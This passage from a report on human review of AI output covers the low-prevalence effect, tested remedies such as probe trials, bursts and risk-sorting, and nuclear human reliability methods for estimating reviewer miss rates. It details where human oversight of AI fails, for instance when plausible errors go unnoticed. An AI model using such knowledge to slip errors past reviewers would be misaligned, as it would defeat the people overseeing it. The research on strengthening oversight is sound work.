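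The NTSB said the second operator and the camera system began to address Uber's poor oversight. The chime would have interrupted this operator repeatedly. It would do less for someone who keeps looking at the road while thinking about something else. The circuit-board inspectors working with a robot may have been similarly distracted while looking at the boards.

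## Tests of ways to catch more rare errors

After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed so many things at once that nobody could tell from its later record which changes helped. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, and over the past two decades they have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Most remedies that reduced misses also increased false alarms or took considerable extra time.

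*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that did little or nothing. Making people wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them half of each display at a time. In two studies, an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between common and rare targets.

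One remedy removed the low-prevalence effect completely but is hard to use. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item in each display that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was there. People often picked the target when there was one, however rare targets were, but they also had to pick something when there wasn't one. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back. An employer could ask reviewers to mark the most doubtful statement in each AI draft, which would at least make them look for one. But reviewers would still have to decide whether that statement was wrong, and the rarity of errors would probably still affect their decision.

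### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and according to Peltier and Becker only one raised the detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016) describe that remedy in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told the volunteers after each of these images whether they had been right. With the bursts, volunteers missed no larger a share of the targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same.

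The bursts added 40% to the work. At that rate, the insurance clerk would review 160 practice decisions a day on top of the usual 400, which would take another 3.2 hours. Fewer bursts would take less time, but Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

Wolfe's group also gave newly trained airport screeners a kind of burst in a 2013 test, in which half the bags in the fourth block contained a threat. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement carried over to the fifth block, when threats were rare again. The fifth block came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

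Signal detection theory predicts that bursts will change the clerk's criterion, c. Prevalence appears in the ideal-observer rule only as a term in c. It doesn't change how a wrong decision looks, so it shouldn't affect how well the clerk can tell wrong from right. If bursts led the clerk to expect one error in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, c would fall by ln(999/99)/3.1, or about 0.75. The miss rate would drop from 30% to 10%, and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.5% to 3.4%. Over a year, the clerk would catch 20 more errors and raise about 2,860 more mistaken objections, or 143 for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs the insurer and its customers.

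Chen and Howe note, however, that bursts raised d′ as well as loosening the criterion in two later studies, the one with airport screeners and one with cytologists, who examine cervical cells for signs of cancer. They suggest that rarity had already lowered d′ for those images. This makes sense if d′ in a search depends on how thoroughly people look as well as how well they judge what they see. Someone who quits early will miss targets that they could easily have recognised, and they may search for longer after a burst. A burst could therefore restore sensitivity that a reviewer loses through hasty searching, but it won't help them recognise an error that they would miss even when errors were common.

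### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets out instead of grouping them in bursts. Students looked for a letter T among 11 or 12 similar-looking Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 probe trials that always contained a T, and marked it with a red circle for three seconds after the student answered. This raised detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a single burst of 50 trials halfway through. Both methods made students take about 8% longer to report that a display had no T.

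In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays, and 80% of the 50 probes contained one of the two.

| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Found the letter common in probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Found the letter rare in probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| Time to declare a display empty | 2.71 s | 2.84 s |

The gain for the second letter could be due to chance. In another version, every probe contained the same letter, and people became no better at finding the other one. The probes had in a sense made that other letter rarer, because it went from 10% of displays to 7.5% once the probes were counted.

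Eye tracking suggested that the probes helped by drawing people's gaze towards items that shared features with the letter they had seen most often. The share of targets that people missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share that they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably. People still inspected roughly 16 or 17 of the 24 items in displays with no target, so the probes changed where they looked first more than how long they kept looking.

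Becker and colleagues think that probes may improve sensitivity, because hits rose without more false alarms. That is possible, but false alarms were so rare in these experiments that the researchers could not calculate sensitivity (d′). Suppose people raised false alarms in 1% of empty displays. If they became more willing to report targets, with no change in sensitivity, and hits rose from 69% to 74%, false alarms would rise only to about 1.5%, which is less than one extra false alarm per student. The eye-tracking results are better evidence that search improved, at least for the kind of target in the probes.

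Probes helped people find the more frequently probed letter even without feedback, which suggests that people were responding to how often they saw a target. But students who got feedback did better overall, and Becker and colleagues recommend giving it because without it, a person who misses a probe learns nothing about how common targets are. They also cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't.

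An employer who plants errors in AI output would need to know what the AI's own errors look like. Planted wrong dates might help the clerk notice wrong dates faster but not help with invented policy clauses. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe's 2007 research with luggage. People found a rare tool more easily when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Real threats and real AI errors vary more than two letters do, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether a mixture of guns, knives and bombs would make people better at finding weapons in general.

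### Feedback that makes a rare target look common

Companies often pay people to label images or text for training AI systems, and they check the labellers by mixing in items with known answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, where 290 labellers judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. Two thirds of the images came from an unlabelled stream in which 20% of cells were cancerous, and labellers got no feedback on these. They did get feedback on the rest, which had known answers. For some labellers, 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, and for others 50%.

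When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individual labellers missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled stream and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, labellers missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The unlabelled images were the same in both conditions.

Two things besides feedback changed, though. The share of cancerous cells across both streams rose from 20% to 30%. The labellers were also competing for prizes of up to $30, and their scores depended only on the feedback images, which they couldn't identify before answering. Someone who wanted to win had good reason to act as if half of all cells were cancerous. A company could probably use both effects to get the same result, but the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

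Epping and colleagues also tried correcting the judgements afterwards. Some labellers gave a probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers averaged nine people's probabilities for each image and adjusted the average p to a new value f:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers. A positive β raises every probability, which corrects for a group that is too reluctant to say "cancer". In one example, about 75% of the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. If α is 1 and β is 1.7, a group probability of 35% becomes 75%, and the image's label changes from "normal" to "cancerous".

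For labellers who had received 20% feedback, this correction lowered the group's miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. A simple vote among nine people who had answered yes or no missed 28%. Correcting each person separately raised individual misses to around 60%, perhaps because each person had seen too few images with known answers to estimate α and β well.

Unlike bursts and probes, the correction takes no extra effort from the people making the judgements. But it needs several people to judge each item and a supply of known errors. An insurer whose AI is wrong once in a thousand decisions would have to plant most of the known errors itself. The labellers were also producing training data, whereas someone approving AI output usually has to decide straight away, before anyone can average their judgement with eight others.

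### Rewards, appeals and untruths

The ideal-observer rule also includes the penalties for misses and false alarms, so changing the payoffs should shift the criterion, just as changing prevalence should. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for three kinds of target that appeared at different rates, and earned points towards entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. But prevalence affected performance more than reward did. An earlier experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a large enough reward could restore detection of rare targets, but two other studies contradicted it.

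Rewards for the clerk might have to be large. The clerk behaves as if one miss were as bad as 42 false alarms. To move c to the midpoint, the clerk would have to treat one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms, about 24 times as many. The insurer could pay a bonus for each confirmed error, but it couldn't charge for misses that nobody discovers. If it paid the bonus without charging for mistaken objections, it would also encourage the clerk to object to everything.

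Appeals to conscience are easier to arrange. In one experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 40 volunteers searched for cancers in mammograms after reading about breast screening. Half read a neutral passage and half read an emotive one about the harm of wrong diagnoses and how their effort might help save lives. Those who read the emotive passage missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms, and took longer over healthy images. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms, possibly because people already took the mammograms seriously. Urging did not help Norman Mackworth's observers, and a message that works on volunteers in a single session may have little effect on someone who reads it every morning.

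The same research tested false feedback. Sixty volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, the researchers told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that its members were missing about 40%. Both figures were made up. This group then missed far fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but it raised more false alarms, and d′ did not reliably change. Falsely telling another group that it was missing only about 16% had no effect. In a second experiment, the researchers exaggerated people's false alarms as well as their misses, hoping to reduce both, but false alarms rose and misses did not reliably fall.

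An employer who tried this would be lying to its staff about their work. An invented miss rate could damage someone's confidence or standing with a manager, and the volunteers who were told they were doing badly reported less motivation than the others. The method would also stop working once reviewers compared their feedback, and they would then have reason to doubt honest feedback too. The insurer could not describe the method in a safety argument that its own clerks might read.

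The insurer could plant known errors and tell the clerk truthfully how many got through. The clerk misses 30% of errors and probably doesn't know it, so the true figure may be alarming enough to bring much of the benefit without deception. Hearing sooner about missed faults helped Drury and Addison's factory inspectors. The insurer should probably report only the misses, though, because Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts with feedback after every item.

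### A second reader or planted targets

Many organisations add a second reviewer when they worry about the first, but the evidence that this reduces the low-prevalence effect is mixed. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues later found that pairs of volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms than single readers did.

Chen and Howe tested whether breast screening could make better use of the second reader's time by comparing two arrangements that took about the same amount of work. In the first, two people independently searched every image, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the second, one person searched each image, which left time for many catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. With these added, 44% of the images the searcher saw contained a target.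 Searchers knew about the catch trials in advance and received feedback on them. Reviewers then checked every image in which the searcher had reported a target.

When the target was a letter T in visual noise, the catch trials probably raised the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1) and probably raised false alarms too. The evidence for higher d′ was weak, at about 3 to 1. People took 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits again probably rose, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

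The study was small, with 14 initial searchers in each experiment, and its volunteers weren't radiologists. But it is a fair test of a choice many employers will face, and it gives no reason to replace a second reader with planted errors when false alarms are a serious problem.

How an employer combines the judgements also matters. Epping and colleagues analysed students who had judged blood cells without feedback, knowing that only 10% were cancerous. On average, each student missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more. If each of three people misses an error with probability m, independently of the others, a majority misses it with probability

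m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses 22%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 65%. Voting reduces random mistakes but strengthens whatever the group already leans towards, which is approval when everybody expects errors to be rare.

An employer could instead act on any single objection. Two clerks who each missed 30% of errors would then let only 9% through, but the employer would act on nearly twice as many mistaken objections as with one clerk. The pair would still miss more errors if both clerks expected errors to be rare. If errors were common enough that each clerk missed only 10%, the pair would let through 1%, so a threefold rise in each clerk's miss rate produces a ninefold rise in the pair's.

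The 9% figure also holds only if the two clerks' misses are independent. Suppose a fifth of the errors are so plausible that each clerk misses 90% of them, and each misses 15% of the rest. Each clerk still misses 30% of all errors, but both miss 18% of them, twice the 9% figure.

Reviewers may miss fewer rare errors if each looks for a different type. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which observers missed fewer rare targets when each searched for one type than when the same person searched for every type. One clerk could check the figures in a claim decision while another checked the policy clauses. But only one clerk would then look for each type of error, so the insurer would have no second clerk to catch what the first missed.

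### Sorting the queue

All these measures leave errors rare in the reviewer's queue. An employer could also have software score each item for risk and send reviewers the riskiest ones. Unlike bursts and probes, this makes real errors more common in what reviewers read, so they are right to expect more of them.

Suppose a scoring model puts 5,000 of the year's 100,000 claim decisions in a high-risk pile, and that pile contains 80 of the 100 errors. If the clerk knows which pile a decision comes from and adjusts to it as an ideal observer would, with the same d′ and the same view of costs as before, the results are:

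| Pile | Decisions | Errors | Prevalence | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% | 6 | 230 |
| Low risk | 95,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 10 | 99 |

Misses fall from 30 to 16, and false alarms from 500 to about 330. The score reduces both because it adds information about each decision. In theory, bursts and probes can't reduce both, because they only change what the clerk expects.

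The clerk misses half of the 20 errors in the low-risk pile, and could miss more in practice. Errors that a model rates as safe are likely to be fluent and plausible, which would make them hard for people to spot too. If the clerk's d′ for those errors were 2 instead of 3.1, the clerk would miss about 18 of the 20. Reading 95,000 decisions to find about two errors is a poor use of time, so the insurer would be tempted to stop reviewing that pile.

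If the insurer skipped review of the low-risk decisions, about 26 errors would escape, slightly fewer than the original 30. The clerk could also spend 20 times as long on each remaining decision. But if the score put fewer than about 76 of the 100 errors in the high-risk pile, more would escape than the clerk misses now. The insurer would also struggle to notice if the score got worse, because a random check of 1,000 low-risk decisions would probably find no errors either way.

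People who do read a low-risk pile may trust the score too much, as Kunar's volunteers seem to have done with cancer-detection software. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, this over-reliance varies with what people hear about the software and how it presents its advice. A clerk may read a decision labelled "low risk" less carefully than a clerk who sees it without the label, even if both know how often the AI is wrong.

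### How far to trust each measure

Raising the prevalence that people experience has the strongest support. Several teams have found that people get more hits with bursts or probes, in tests with luggage, cells and letters, and two of the studies tested people trained for the work. The effect on false alarms is uncertain, since they rose in some experiments and stayed near zero in others. Balanced feedback has the next strongest support. The evidence comes mainly from one field experiment, but it was fairly large and tested people doing paid work, and the result fits what other studies have found about expectation.

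Laboratory studies of adding a second independent reader have had mixed results, and the benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same errors. The evidence for rewards and appeals is weaker, because the studies are small or conflict with each other. False feedback reduces misses, but an employer should still rule it out. Sorting output by a risk score could help more than any of these if the score is accurate, so an employer should test the score on the kinds of error that matter before letting reviewers skip items scored as low-risk.

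The experiments on bursts, probes, rewards and catch trials used images, which people search by eye. Checking an AI's text or code often means working out what should be there, so the gains may differ. Two of the measures have been used with AI output. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already send experts the outputs that an AI judge scores lowest. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, but the study did not include the long runs of correct code that can make reviewers stop looking.

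## What nuclear human reliability methods say about checkers

An insurer that adopted some of these measures would still need to estimate how often its clerk misses an error. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have made such estimates since the 1970s, because a reactor's safety depends partly on people who operate valves, read instruments and check each other's work. Their discipline, human reliability analysis, includes published error probabilities for checkers and rules for combining them.

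### From a task to a number

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, tell analysts estimating a human error probability (HEP) to start by visiting the plant, walking through the task and breaking it into steps at which something could go wrong. The analyst gives each possible error a base probability and adjusts it for conditions such as training and stress (performance shaping factors). The analyst then allows for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, and finally considers whether someone might notice the error in time to correct it.

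SPAR-H, a simplified American method, is a good place to see the arithmetic. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduce its worksheets. The base value is 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is going on, and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the base value by a number for each of eight factors. For diagnosis at a running reactor, the multipliers are:

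| Factor | Best rating | Worst rating short of certain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stress | 1 | 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 0.5 | 50 |
| Design of displays and controls | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 | 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 |

Reviewing a claim decision is mostly diagnosis. If an analyst rated all eight factors as normal, the clerk's HEP would be 0.01, a thirtieth of the 30% miss rate in the running example. Rating the decisions as moderately complex (×2) and the clerk as tired (×5) would raise it to 0.1. If the written procedures were also poor (×5), the multipliers would come to 50. When three or more ratings are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1:

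HEP = 0.01 × F / [0.01 × (F − 1) + 1]

Here F is the product of the multipliers, and an F of 50 gives an HEP of about 0.34. An analyst can therefore reach a realistic figure for the clerk only by rating the clerk's working conditions as poor. None of the eight factors is the error rate of the work under review, so with the same ratings the clerk would get the same HEP whether the AI was wrong once in ten decisions or once in ten thousand.

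### Published values for checkers

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is older and more detailed. Its main text is a handbook that Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, first issued as a draft. The final version of THERP, from 1983, has separate values for people who check somebody else's work:

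| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine, using written material such as a checklist | 0.1 |
| Routine, without written material | 0.2 |
| One-off, when something has alerted the checker | 0.05 |
| Active, such as taking a special measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine, by a second checker | 0.5 |

Each value has an uncertainty factor of 5, so the plausible range for a routine check with a checklist is 0.02 to 0.5. The volunteers who looked for tools at 1% prevalence missed 30% of them, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Both miss rates are within that range but three times the central value of 0.1. An analyst who used that value for such people would overstate the reduction in risk by a factor of three.

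The comparison is loose. A tumour can be faint and anywhere in the image, whereas someone checking that a valve is shut knows exactly where to look. Plant workers also seldom make mistakes, so their checkers are already looking for something rare, and the 0.1 may include some of the low-prevalence effect. If it does, nobody can tell how much, because the value doesn't change with the error rate. The closest thing to a term for prevalence is the lower value for an alerted checker. An alert gives the checker a reason to expect an error, which should loosen the criterion as a higher error rate would.

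THERP's values also imply that written material halves the number of misses. Fosshage tested a related idea in *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance* by giving a simple checklist to observers verifying a basic assembly task. The checklist had only a limited effect on their performance. One experiment with an easy task isn't enough to reject THERP's values, but an insurer shouldn't assume that giving the clerk a checklist will halve misses.

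HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1986 and also multiplies a base value for the type of task. For long inactivity or repetitive work with little mental demand, its multiplier is 1.1 for the first half-hour and 1.05 for each hour after that. If these multipliers compound, the HEP rises by about 18% over two hours and by nearly 60% over eight. This effect is smaller than the one in Mackworth's clock test and closer to what researchers found among mammogram readers. But HEART has no comparable multiplier for rarity, which raised misses fourfold in the search for tools.

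HEART also multiplies the error probability of the person doing the work by up to 3 when the work gets little or no independent checking. If removing a check can at most triple the errors that get through, the checker must have been missing at least a third of all errors. That miss rate is much higher than THERP's 0.1 and close to the clerk's 30%.

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H have no explicit term for how often the checked work is wrong. HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but infrequent or new. It doesn't measure how often errors occur, but describes somebody who doesn't know how to handle an unusual event. The clerk would know what to do about a wrong decision but has difficulty noticing it.

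### Where the values came from

Bell and Swain acknowledged that few records of actual error rates existed, so most of THERP's values were extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to demand similar behaviour. The uncertainty ranges were subjective judgements, not statistical confidence limits. The values also assumed qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working under normal conditions and no more than the ideal amount of stress. Most described failures to follow a rule or procedure. There was relatively little information about errors of interpretation, such as when a reviewer decides that a misleading summary is fine.

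In 1983 Bell and Swain expected simulator exercises and a planned data bank to reduce the guesswork considerably. Decades later, the NRC still relied on an expert panel for the HEPs in the version of the new IDHEAS method that covers events at a running reactor. That version makes better use of cognitive psychology than THERP does, but it models trained control-room crews who have a procedure for the disturbance they are responding to, whereas the clerk works alone and has no sign that today's decisions include a bad one. The NRC has since extended IDHEAS to other kinds of work and compiled human error data for it. The extended method accounts for mental fatigue and familiarity with the scenario, but it has no separate factor for the rarity of what a person is trying to detect.

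Expert estimates of human error probabilities are hard to verify. An NRC-sponsored study examined whether experts could produce them by systematically comparing tasks. The experts' estimates were consistent, but there were no actual error frequencies to test them against. Experts who trained on the same handbook might agree and still be wrong.

Analysts have nevertheless applied THERP in new fields. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* describes a method that applies it to mistakes in software development, on the stated assumption that those mistakes are errors of diagnosis, omission or commission like those in a plant. Using a THERP value for a person reviewing AI output would require a similar assumption, with the added difficulty that the work comes from a machine.

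### When a second check fails too

The rules for dependence may be more useful to an insurer than the base values. Let N be the probability that the second of two checkers misses an error, judged on its own. If the first checker has already missed that error, THERP replaces N with a higher probability that depends on how closely the two checks are linked. SPAR-H uses the same formulas:

| Dependence | Second checker's miss probability | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.3 | Both miss, if each misses 30% alone |
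|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 34% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 51% | 65% | 20% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The formulas limit the benefit of a second check, however good the second checker is. Even with low dependence, the second checker's miss probability can't fall below 5%, so a second check can reduce escaped errors by a factor of 20 at most. With high dependence, it removes less than half of them.

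To choose a level of dependence, a SPAR-H analyst asks whether the two actions involve the same crew, happen close together in time, take place in the same location and are prompted by different cues. If two clerks in the same office count as different crews, their dependence is moderate when the second checks a decision right after the first, and low when the second checks it much later. For a series of checkers, SPAR-H also sets dependence to at least moderate for the third failure in a row and at least high for the fourth.

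These questions don't cover some reasons two reviewers of AI output might fail together. Both may expect the AI to be right, or the error may look plausible to anyone. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the errors were very plausible, the second clerk missed 60% of the errors the first had missed. That is close to high dependence, even if the clerks worked in different buildings and different weeks. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated system had failed to flag, which also suggests that an extra person can add little.

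Another gap in the formulas is that they allow one failure to make the next more likely but not less likely. Someone who notices a slip may take more care afterwards, as the programmers perhaps did after seeing one of the agent's defects.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how far a reviewer depends on the machine. In the circuit board experiment, people missed 16% of the five defects the robot had left unmarked when they worked alone, and 34% when they worked with the robot. Starting from 16%, THERP's formulas give a miss rate of 28% for moderate dependence and 58% for high dependence, so the measured 34% is a little above moderate. The formulas were not meant for this use, and one experiment can't validate them, but an analyst who assumed that the robot had no influence on the inspectors would have understated their misses by about half.

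### What British inspectors look for

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its guidance for inspectors on judging claims about human reliability, *Human Reliability Analysis* (NS-TAST-GD-063, 2022), does not prescribe a method, and ONR accepts that some safety cases need no numbers. Where a company does give a human error probability, ONR expects a qualitative task analysis to support it. The company should first show that people can do the task under the conditions they will face, including over long periods if the task requires it.

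If a company takes a human error probability (HEP) from a database, it should show that the original task and conditions were similar enough to its own. The insurer would therefore have to explain why a value for checking valves applies to reading claim decisions. ONR is also wary of HEPs based on operating records alone, because people may under-report failures, and an insurer's error log would have the same weakness.

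ONR tells inspectors to look closely at any single or combined HEP below 1E-05, or one in 100,000. Multiplying several reviewers' miss rates can easily produce a number that small. Suppose an insurer says that three reviewers check each decision and that each misses 2% of errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss an error 8 times in a million. With low dependence for the second reviewer and moderate dependence for the third, all three would miss it 220 times in a million, about 28 times as often. An inspector might also ask why the company relies so heavily on people when an engineered safeguard could do the job.

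Even after an allowance for dependence, ONR expects a cap, called a human performance limiting value, on the combined reliability claimed for all the human actions in a sequence. A heavy workload or a poor safety culture can affect everyone at once, and when the calculated probability of the known errors is tiny, errors that nobody predicted may be the larger risk. The company has to justify the cap it uses, and it must analyse dependence first rather than use the cap as a substitute. SPAR-H has a similar safeguard, a minimum value for the HEP, which is the last step in the NRC's guidance for the method.

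Several of ONR's other warnings apply almost directly to AI review. ONR treats over-reliance on automated protection as a form of dependence between a person and a system, and expects companies to look for design changes that reduce it. It is sceptical of lower HEPs justified only by people having plenty of time, unless something during that time, such as an alarm or a shift handover, would prompt them to notice the mistake. Similarly, an insurer that halved the clerk's quota could not assume that misses would fall much if the clerk had no reason to look again. ONR also wants companies to consider deliberate departures from procedure that aren't malicious. Approving a decision without reading it would count, as would watching television in a self-driving test car.

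ONR comes closest to the problem of rarity when it discusses actions that people will seldom have to take. It says these actions need more analysis because they will be unfamiliar, whereas a company might argue that they need little because they are so unlikely to be required. ONR is again concerned with how well people perform an unfamiliar task, and it offers no multiplier for failing to notice that the task is needed. But the principle suits AI review well, because a better AI gives its reviewer fewer occasions to object and so less practice at objecting.

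A cautious insurer could avoid the question by setting the clerk's HEP to 1, which assumes that the clerk catches nothing. If the risk is still acceptable, the argument doesn't depend on the clerk. ONR allows companies to make this calculation, but they must still show that they have identified every important human error, and they still have a duty to make reasonable improvements.

### Computers, AI and human supervision

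Much of the published data dates from when controls were dials and switches. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), Frazer Nash's report for the British nuclear regulator, ONR, found that companies usually relied on methods older than computer interfaces to support claims about people using computers. Research for the regulator about ten years earlier had shown that these methods can be poor at quantifying errors in human–computer interaction. The report also found that newer methods for identifying and quantifying errors of thought were not yet fully developed. It concluded that companies should put more weight on showing that their designers had looked for likely errors and reduced them.

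ONR has since commissioned work on AI from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) identifies undetected errors as a significant concern and notes that a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to tell from a correct one. Adelard considers a human in the loop, who mediates all or key decisions, the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI, but adds that this may not suit systems that decide rapidly or process large volumes of data. The clerk's 400 decisions a day arguably already fit that description.

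Adelard distinguishes noticing that something may be wrong from establishing that it is. It wants operators to raise a concern even if the investigation finds no fault. This is sound advice in signal detection terms, because it asks people to loosen their criterion and accept more false alarms. Adelard also says that operators need to be vigilant, which is harder to arrange because Mackworth's observers were missing more signals after only half an hour. Adelard gives no miss rate for a supervisor of AI and calls for more research into how people can detect AI errors.

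Stein's paper on AI-assisted safety review gives no HEP either, but it proposes practical ways to keep one from rising. Stein argues that existing American and international guidance covers how regulators should judge a plant's automation and needs to be extended to regulators' own use of AI. For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein proposes that a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's conclusion. This would make the reviewer's mistakes less dependent on the AI's, and it should help with invented or misleading findings because the reviewer would have something to compare them with. Because this is expensive, Stein would limit it to cases where a missed error would be serious enough to justify the cost.

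Stein also recommends blind tests with inserted errors, repeated over time, because a reviewer's performance when a system is new may not predict performance two years later. A fall in detection could warn an organisation before a real error got through. Stein would also track acceptance rates, though these are much harder to interpret. Other proposals include regular practice without the AI, so that staff keep the skill to judge it, and a named person responsible for each judgement. Stein cites experimental evidence that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors with automation, while merely following a procedure does not give the same protection.

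Stein gives two incidents from the 2003 Iraq war as examples of an organisation failing to preserve independent checking. Operators of the American Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on verifying its classifications. The operators had far less time than a regulator reading a safety report, but a regulator could also train people to rely on a system without teaching them how to check it.

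### Why analysts use the numbers anyway

The best reason for an analyst to give a number despite such thin data is that a safety argument already contains one, even if nobody writes it down. A company that installs a reviewer and then treats the remaining risk as negligible has in effect assumed an HEP near zero. If the analyst writes 0.1 on a worksheet, an inspector has a specific figure to challenge.

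An uncertain human error probability (HEP) can also be enough for a decision. Bell and Swain recommend a sensitivity analysis where warranted, in which the analyst changes an estimate to see how much the overall result changes. If a plant or an insurer would be acceptably safe even with a reviewer who missed half of all errors, it matters little whether the true figure is 10% or 30%. The analysis can also show, without a precise HEP, that a design is fragile because its safety depends on the reviewer missing no more than 2%.

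Much of the benefit comes from the task analysis. An analyst who sits with the clerk might find that the policy document takes four minutes to open, or that an objection needs a manager's signature. The insurer could fix both without knowing the clerk's miss rate to within a factor of five. The dependence formulas are crude too, but they are probably more accurate than assuming that two people in the same office err independently.

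These arguments support using the methods to compare designs and expose assumptions. They give much less support to presenting 0.1, a table value for valve checkers, as the miss rate of someone who reviews AI output. THERP's developers wouldn't have defended that, since Bell and Swain told analysts to use better data on human performance wherever they could find it.

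## Estimating how often a reviewer of AI output will miss an error

A human error probability (HEP) of 0.3 is a more realistic first guess for the clerk than a table value for people who check valves. Both volunteers and radiologists missed rare targets at that rate, but they were searching pictures, which is different from reading claim decisions, code or a log of an agent's actions.

### From pictures to text, code and actions

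Rarity seems to matter outside visual search too. In *You shall not pass*, people compared pairs of faces to detect fake IDs. Across three experiments, they made more errors on the fakes when fakes were rare, and they were comparatively confident in those errors. Checking a decision against the policy it cites is more like comparing two faces than like searching a suitcase.

The biggest difference from baggage screening is probably that a reviewer of AI output often has to work out that something is wrong. A screener can recognise a gun by sight, but code that ignores refunds looks normal until someone thinks to test a refund. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which describe how a program should behave. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions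 but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

If calling an incorrect assertion incorrect counts as a hit, these figures imply a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 3.1 for the clerk. A low d′ should also make the rarity of errors more harmful, because the ideal-observer rule divides the effect of prevalence by d′. The table shows what the rule predicts for two reviewers who both think one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms.

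| Prevalence | Errors missed with a d′ of 3.1 | Errors missed with a d′ of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 28% | Nearly 100% |

Real people don't follow the rule exactly, but it suggests that rarity does the most harm where errors are hardest to recognise.

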